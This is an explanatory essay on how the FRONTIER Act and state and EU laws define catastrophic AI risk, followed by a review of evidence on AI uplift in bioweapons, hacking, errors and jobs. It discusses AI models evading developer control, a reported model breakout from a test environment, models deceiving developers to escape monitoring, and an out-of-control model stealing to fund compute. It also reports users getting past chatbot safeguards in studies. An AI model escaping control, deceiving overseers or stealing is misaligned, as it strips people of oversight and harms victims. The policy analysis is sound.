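A compute threshold determines which developers a frontier-AI law covers, and a separate definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which harms they must look for. The most detailed federal definition is in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan in July 2026, as a narrower successor to the draft they published in June. California, New York and Illinois have laws with similar definitions. All of these definitions leave out some events that most people would call catastrophes.

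### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
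- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause serves the mass-destruction rationale, and the clause on evading control serves the existential-risk rationale. The clause on unsupervised crime can serve either, because it covers both a criminal who misuses an AI agent by telling it to rob banks and leaving it unsupervised, and an out-of-control model that starts stealing on its own initiative, perhaps to pay for more computing power. The bill treats both cases alike, which is sensible because investigators may need months to find out whether anyone gave the order.

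No clause addresses societal disruption. Theft by false pretences comes closest, since it could cover automated scams. But scams usually consist of many small thefts, and a scammer who reads the replies is supervising the model.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, however many people it killed. It also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model. This second exclusion is meant for textbook knowledge, but it could be hard to apply in a case about a homemade weapon. An expert's most useful advice is often a diagnosis of why a particular experiment failed, which no textbook contains, even if every fact behind it is in print. The weapons clause refers to "assistance", which would cover such advice, while the exclusion refers to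 "information", so a court would have to decide how the two fit together.

### Six cases under the bill

A developer must report any "critical safety incident", a wider category than catastrophic harm. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

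The table applies both definitions to six invented cases.

| Case | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion? | Listed cause? | Catastrophic harm? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen made with a model's non-public help kills 60 people | Yes | Weapons help | Yes | Yes |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants | No | None | No | No |
| 60 people die after separate conversations with a chatbot | Not in a single incident | None | No | No |
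| A model breaks into networks unsupervised and does $300 million of damage | No | Unsupervised cyberattack | No | If the developer lost control of it |
| A model's actions cause a market fall that destroys only share value | No, however large the fall | Depends on the actions | No | If the developer lost control of it |
| A model escapes control and harms no one | No | Evasion of control | No | Yes |

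The drafters most obviously had the pathogen case in mind, but even there the developer might have a defence. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, so the developer could argue that nobody could have expected the model to give such help. The developer might also learn of its model's part in the attack long after the deaths, and its 72 hours to report begin only when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

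The hiring tool fails each of the laws' tests. If each of the 100,000 applicants lost $20,000 in wages, the total would be $2 billion, but a job someone never got can hardly be counted as their property, and rejecting an applicant is not one of the listed crimes. Most hiring tools are also far too small to be frontier models.

The chatbot deaths are harder to dismiss, because there are 60 of them, as many as in the pathogen case. A lawyer could argue that they form a single incident if one faulty update caused them all. The cause would still be a problem, because encouraging a suicide is neither help with weapons nor one of the listed crimes. The House shutdown bill would be more useful, because it counts any unintended conduct by a covered system that kills ten people.

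Whether a cyberattack qualifies as a catastrophe under these laws can depend on whether its victims' losses are added together. In 2017 the shipping company Maersk estimated that the NotPetya worm had cost it up to $300 million. The White House estimated the damage to all victims at about $10 billion. If an AI model released such a worm unsupervised, Maersk's loss alone would fall below the damage threshold, but the whole attack would qualify if a court treated it as one incident.

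Shares are different because the bill's definition of property excludes any loss in the value of equity. This makes sense, since a 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion is a loss of $10 billion, and without the exclusion an ordinary fall like that could count as a catastrophe. But the bill has no such exclusion for bonds. An extortion attempt by an unsupervised model might therefore qualify if it reduced the value of bonds by $2 billion, but would not if it affected only share prices, even if the loss was $2 trillion.

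The FRONTIER Act improves most on California's law when a model escapes without causing harm, because California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads the federal version as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report its models' breakout in July 2026 if one of them was large enough to be a frontier model. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still argue that it had kept control because it could have switched the model off. Reports of harmless escapes are probably the most valuable part of the bill for the existential-risk rationale.

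### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal definition takes most of its wording from California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the exclusion of share values. The main difference is that SB 53's weapons clause covers "expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not with cyber weapons. If a hacker used a chatbot's advice to do $2 billion of damage and supervised every step, the federal bill could cover it but SB 53 would not, because SB 53 mentions cyberattacks only when a model acts without human oversight.

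California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that developers have no duty to reduce the catastrophic risks they find. The law does require large developers to follow their published frameworks, but they decide how demanding those frameworks are.

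New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also covered distilled models and set a minimum training cost of $100 million, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Removing the rule on distilled models matters most under the mass-destruction rationale.

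CSIS reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have independent evaluations, whereas California and New York only ask them to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Legislators in those two states removed a requirement for outside checks from earlier versions of their bills.

These differences are mostly procedural. The states largely agree on the harms, and none of the three laws would cover the hiring tool or the fall in share prices.

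### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would put developers into three tiers, and each tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
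| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; send it regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Have a licensed organisation judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

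A developer would also have to tell the police within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law with an empty framework, as it might in California. Most violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they continued.

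The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed organisations, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would assess whether the framework is good enough. They would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommended correction, and the organisation would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate.

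But the bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the corrections. It sets penalties for refusing access or failing to file the response, so a company that filed on time but declined the advice would apparently have complied. The Under Secretary's regulations might close this gap, because they must address the circumstances in which corrective action becomes compulsory.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, written before the bill's introduction, compares the arrangement with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law under which auditors check US companies' financial controls. The paper warns that such checks become a formality unless the standard has a firm minimum. Under the bill, an auditor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury,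 which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company first and let it fix the problem, but could skip the warning if there was no time. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and a decision would be due within another 30. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

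These powers suit both rationales that the definition serves. An order could stop a company from using a model internally, as a law based on the existential-risk rationale must allow. It would also cover later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, so a company could not escape the order by distilling the model. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it could do little about weights the developer had already published.

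The word "imminent" may cause disputes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary act against any model that carries such a chance today, even if an attack might be years away. A company would argue that "imminent" means the harm itself must be near. On that reading, the company might have to report a model that had escaped once without hurting anyone, but the Secretary might have no power to restrict it.

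The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would replace improvised measures, such as the export letter that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, with a procedure that has deadlines and court review. A government could still try to justify another such letter on different grounds, such as the risk that a foreign buyer might misuse the model for espionage.

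### Why officials could only raise the thresholds

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that bring a developer under the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as a way to keep the law aimed at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms when setting the thresholds, but such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the bill would not allow.

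This restriction limits how far an official could extend the law without a vote in Congress. It would do little harm under the existential-risk rationale but is a serious defect under the mass-destruction rationale, because the law would stop covering a dangerous model once developers could train it cheaply enough.

Only Congress could change the figures for casualties and property damage. Inflation would gradually make the $1 billion threshold easier to meet. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the Maersk-sized intrusion would still fall well short of the threshold.

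### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The verification organisations would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safety measures adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, this means that a model passes if

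anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits, and the auditor values a life at $10 million, a little less than US agencies do when they assess safety rules. The model has a 10% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or $10 billion, so the model passes easily, a result that would appall most people.

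The test is lenient because it compares the total benefits with the total risk. Suppose a filter costing $50 million would halve the chance of the attack. It would save $5 billion in expected losses, a hundred times its cost, but the test wouldn't require it because the model already passes without it. American negligence law has a better rule, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Hand's rule would require the filter, however useful the model was.

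The opposite problem arises if the possible loss is extinction. The bill has no upper limit on casualties, so the same test applies to 51 deaths and to eight billion. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion (8 × 10^16 dollars). The model with $100 billion of benefits would then pass only if its chance of causing extinction were below

10^11 ÷ (8 × 10^16) = 1.25 × 10^-6

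or about one in 800,000. Even with $1 trillion of benefits, the limit would be one in 80,000. No test of a model can establish a probability that small. The auditor would have to guess, and a guess of one in ten thousand would fail nearly every model, while a guess of one in ten million would pass nearly every model. If the auditor also counted the future generations who would never be born, the loss could be so large that almost any risk above zero would fail.

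A defender of the bill could reply that all safety regulation involves some balancing, and that a law that ignored benefits might keep a cure for cancer off the market because of a remote danger. This is a good reason to consider benefits, but Congress could do so without applying the same test to losses of every size. It could require every precaution that is worth its cost, as negligence law does, and also cap the probability of the very worst outcomes, however large the benefits. Nobody can yet calculate that probability for an AI model, so for extinction it would be more practical to list warning signs that a model must not show in tests.

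The bill also does not specify whose benefits count. "Anticipated benefits" could include a company's profits, its customers' savings and medical discoveries. The company will usually know the most about these benefits, and it has a strong incentive to predict large ones.

### The EU's wider definition

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

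A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example in an election.

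Weapons, hacking and loss of control also appear in the American definition. The risk of manipulation reflects part of the societal-disruption rationale. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law.

Several of the six cases would therefore be treated differently in Europe. A single death can count as a "serious incident" there, so a provider of one of the most capable models would probably have to report any of the 60 chatbot deaths it learned its model had caused. The Act's definition of systemic risk has no exception for share prices. The hiring tool would still not be a systemic risk, but it would be subject to the separate duties for high-risk uses from December 2027.

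The EU's definition is also much vaguer, because a company can check whether a harm meets a threshold of 50 but has no comparable way to measure harm to "society as a whole". This uncertainty is tolerable when the duty is to assess a risk and record the result, since a company that investigates too much has only wasted some effort. It would be much less tolerable if harm defined this vaguely were grounds for an emergency shutdown. A legislature could reasonably use a wide definition for assessments and a narrow one for orders, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same narrow definition for both.

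Some developers' own policies also cover models that could automate AI research, an ability that is not among the Code's four named risks or mentioned in the FRONTIER Act's definition. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published frontier AI safety policies. Some of these policies set thresholds for this ability, which is a major concern under the existential-risk rationale because a system that can design its successors might improve faster than people can check it.

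### Proposals since July

The breakout at OpenAI became public around the time the FRONTIER Act was introduced, and it soon led to demands for changes to the bill. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for it to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

In June, Anthropic proposed a framework with four categories of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thinks the bill has good provisions on company security, containment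 failures and automated AI research, but is much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence, so a company could choose the least demanding one. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

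Courts protect companies from arbitrary officials, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after the June letter. But the FRONTIER Act also provides for court review, after the Secretary has acted. This order matters a great deal under the mass-destruction rationale, because if review came first, an attacker could get the help he needed while the lawyers were still preparing their case.

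Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November 2026. The July text would have overridden some state laws, but the version that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe would leave stronger state laws in place.

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs named threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and described the proposal as a floor that states could build on. The sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text, so the bill's scope will depend on how they define those dangers.

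The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, the government could not fine a company merely for missing a deadline. The accord will still create some demand for auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require large numbers of them.

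### What preemption would remove

The June draft, known as the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state law broadly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier-AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The narrower July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the act's targets.

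The text expressly preserved state laws that apply to everyone, as well as state rules on how businesses use AI, the protection of minors, and the state's own use of AI. It would therefore have divided state law largely by rationale.

| State rule | Main rationale | Effect of the July text |
|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's safety frameworks and incident reports | Mass destruction and existential risk | Overridden |
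| Illinois's independent evaluations | Mass destruction and existential risk | Overridden |
| Colorado's notices and explanations for automated decisions | Societal disruption | Kept |
| California's protections for children who use companion chatbots | Societal disruption | Kept |
| A ban on releasing a model that fails a weapons test (hypothetical) | Mass destruction | Probably kept, unless it required outside certification |
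| A duty on developers to report adults' suicides linked to chatbots (hypothetical) | Societal disruption | Possibly overridden |

The usual argument for such a division is that a pathogen or an escaped model threatens the whole country, whereas a state can reasonably decide how its own employers treat applicants. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also proposes this division, leaving states free to legislate outside cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. It adds that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

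The division makes sense if the federal rules are at least as strong as the state rules they replace. The July text would have left a gap, because its section on state laws would have taken effect immediately, while large developers would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks and complete their first audits. California could have lost the power to enforce its own framework requirement months before the federal one applied. The word "new" is also unclear, since a company would argue that SB 53's duties were new and California would reply that they were older than the federal law.

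The hypothetical ban on releasing a model would probably survive because it doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. Anthropic's leaked draft would have ruled out such a ban too. Hashim reports that it would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Since the draft also set a demanding procedure for federal action, it could have left nobody able to stop a dangerous model quickly.

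Even a carefully drafted preemption clause can override a state law that it should leave in place. The July text defined incident reporting to include "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting it to frontier models or to catastrophes. It might therefore have preempted a state rule requiring developers to report adults' suicides after conversations with a chatbot. No federal rule would have replaced it, because 60 separate deaths are not a critical safety incident under the same bill. Congress could avoid this by limiting preemption to incidents that developers must already report to the federal government.

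## How much danger AI adds: the evidence

The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause covers only help that is not publicly available. To apply it, a court would have to work out how much a model adds to what a person could already find. How much AI adds matters for all three rationales, because a law against AI-assisted attacks, AI errors or runaway AI is worthwhile only if AI makes those things more likely or worse. Researchers have tested some of these claims in controlled experiments. The evidence for others is much weaker, consisting only of incident counts and companies' own explanations.

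### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, chatbots were outperforming biologists on biology questions. According to a METR essay (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on this, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the chatbots' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on five practice tasks that together model the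 production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers chose the sample size expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

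The chatbot group did get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the other group completed the step. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that chatbots made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success, but a tenfold gain looks very unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

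The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

Many people explained the result by "tacit knowledge", the feel for laboratory work that comes only with practice. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND offered another explanation after reading the participants' chats and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looked at one task that began with a planning step done on a computer. The original records listed 56 people in the chatbot group as having got that step right. The reanalysis found that only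 29 of them had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. The others had often received bad advice from a chatbot. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though nobody can tell whether the people with bad plans would have succeeded with good ones.

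SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on beginners' inexperience for protection. The 2025 trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet-only group completed one task that experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But more than nine in ten participants failed the core sequence, even though they had all the equipment.

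Other laboratory evidence is limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the pilot was far too small to be conclusive.

### Tests on paper and tests of experts

Several groups have tested people on problems or written plans, which is cheaper and safer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had novices write plans for hypothetical attacks, and experts then rated the plans. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates for its report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The developer Reflection tested novices for the *Beam Model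 Technical Report* (2026).

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | Search engine only | Materially better plans for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones |
| Anthropic | 18 biologists with doctorates | Internet only | Better plans with the model, but none complete |
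| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Another AI model | 17 of the 20 scored zero |

The fourfold gain is the largest effect in any of these experiments. Experts had also taken four of the tests, without AI and with 15 to 30 minutes a question, and novices with chatbots beat them on three. But the chatbots often scored higher alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

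Together, the fourfold gain and the laboratory result suggest that chatbots help people answer questions but not do the laboratory work. This is probably the best reading of the evidence from mid-2025, since both experiments used models of about the same age. But the experiments measured different things in different people, and the laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling.

The Amazon study shows that an AI can give impressive answers without providing uplift. Experts judged the AI's instruction to be as good as a specialist's in 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the type of weapon. For three of the four types, however, the plans as a whole were not materially better than plans people wrote with a search engine. The study counted only improvements that were statistically reliable and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could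 only estimate whether they would work. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the new version no longer exceeded the study's limits.

Reflection concluded from its test that neither model gives novices material help, but the test supports a weaker conclusion because it had no group without AI and only ten people per model. If a model enabled one novice in twenty to write a workable plan, a group of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time. The mass-destruction argument is about rare successes, so small trials can offer little reassurance even when nearly everyone fails.

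Anthropic's results suggest that AI helps trained people more reliably. Graders counted the critical errors in each biologist's plan, meaning errors that would each have ruined the work. People who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for users of an earlier Claude model, and their plans were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. But the best plan still had two critical errors. In a separate exercise, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophe, and graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

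In September 2026, Anthropic reported that biology experts gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them meaningful time. This part of the testing had no control group. Anthropic also noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. In a defensive exercise on crop disease, however, general biologists working with AI specialists wrote plans that graders couldn't reliably distinguish from plans by plant-disease specialists.

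If that holds for attacks too, the people AI makes more dangerous are mainly trained scientists working outside their field. There are far fewer of them than chatbot users, but many more than experts on any one pathogen. Rules requiring checks on who is asking would then be more useful than rules designed only to stop amateurs.

A larger laboratory trial with current models would be the best test of how much AI helps novices make pathogens. If people with chatbots completed the core tasks three times as often as people without them, anyone who thinks AI adds little to a search engine should reconsider. If the two groups did equally well even though the models no longer gave bad advice, those who fear that novices will make pathogens at home should accept that the need for practical skill still protects the public. They could still worry about experts, on whom there seems to be no comparable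 trial.

### Software flaws and cyberattacks

AI's effect on hacking is easier to see. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that newly recorded software flaws had passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

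More recorded software flaws don't necessarily lead to more attacks. The flaws exist before anyone records them, and a company that finds one first can fix it before criminals exploit it. Attackers already had plenty of known flaws to choose from, and many of the new ones are in obscure programs or give an intruder little of value. Breaking in is also only part of a crime. A gang that holds a hospital's files for ransom still has to pick a victim, find the files and collect the money.

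But if the share was 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. This count doesn't measure the number of attacks, because criminals may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single bank. Some exploitation also comes to light months later, so the 2026 figure may still rise.

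The time between finding a flaw and fixing it matters more than the number of flaws found. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Smaller projects are less able to keep up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of the flaws Anthropic's AI had found. The public ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had therefore been fixed, though some of the reports may have been recent.

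James Wang's claim that AI makes deliberate misuse only incrementally worse fits this record moderately well. The laboratory trial is consistent with it, at least for the models of 2025. For hacking, the claim is wrong about the discovery of flaws, which more than doubled in a year, but it could still be right about the damage. Figures for victims and losses would be a better test. If both rose severalfold while AI tools spread among criminals, Wang's claim would be hard to defend. If the number of recorded flaws doubled again in 2027 and losses stayed flat, people who expect AI to favour attackers should concede that defenders are keeping up.

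### Mistakes in law, medicine and hiring

Evidence of everyday AI errors is plentiful but hard to turn into a rate. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, usually citations. By November 2025 it listed more than 500. The database includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a court dealt with it, so the true number is higher. Some of the growth in listed cases may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Calculating how often AI fails would also require knowing how many lawyers use it and get the citations right.

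In medicine, AI can now diagnose test cases much more accurately than doctors. In a study Microsoft published in *Science*, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. The old finding that ChatGPT misdiagnosed eight in ten paediatric cases, which Wang cites, is therefore a poor guide to current systems.

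But a good diagnostic system doesn't ensure that patients get good advice. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. On their own, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Users left out important details or failed to act on good suggestions. The experiment needs repeating with newer chatbots, which may ask better questions.

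The biology experiments also found that people using chatbots did worse than the chatbots did alone. Regulators who rely on tests of the model alone can therefore overestimate both its dangers and its benefits. A company that wants to sell a medical chatbot to the public should test it with members of the public.

Language models have shown bias in tests of CV screening. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three language models to match CVs to job descriptions, varying only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in 11%. The researchers did not test the products that employers buy, which may add corrections or further errors.

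A human reviewer may not correct for bias in an AI's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, the participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was strongly biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. The participants were volunteers, not recruiters, but the result counts against Colorado's law, which relies on human review instead of tests for bias.

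Independent auditors could help show whether existing law is enough or hiring software needs new rules by comparing different groups' selection rates at hundreds of firms before and after the firms adopted AI screening. The case for special rules would be much weaker if the gaps between groups stayed the same or narrowed, and much stronger if the gaps widened and few applicants sued.

### Jobs

Claims about AI and job loss mix evidence about the reasons companies give for layoffs with evidence about what happens to employment. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

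The figure depends on what employers choose to say, and it leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI.

The overall figures show no collapse in employment. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in total, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The margin of error on the monthly change is more than 100,000, so employment may have risen. Hiring had also stalled, as it would if employers were using AI instead of recruiting, but high interest rates or weak demand could have the same effect. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs do not make up for the layoffs, because a dismissed copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

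*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) makes a better comparison, using payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It accounted for shocks that affected whole firms and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The study measured the change in employment but inferred AI's role from the type of work, without observing which employers used AI.

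Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the workforce as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release (*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, 2025). The two results are compatible, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Both are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

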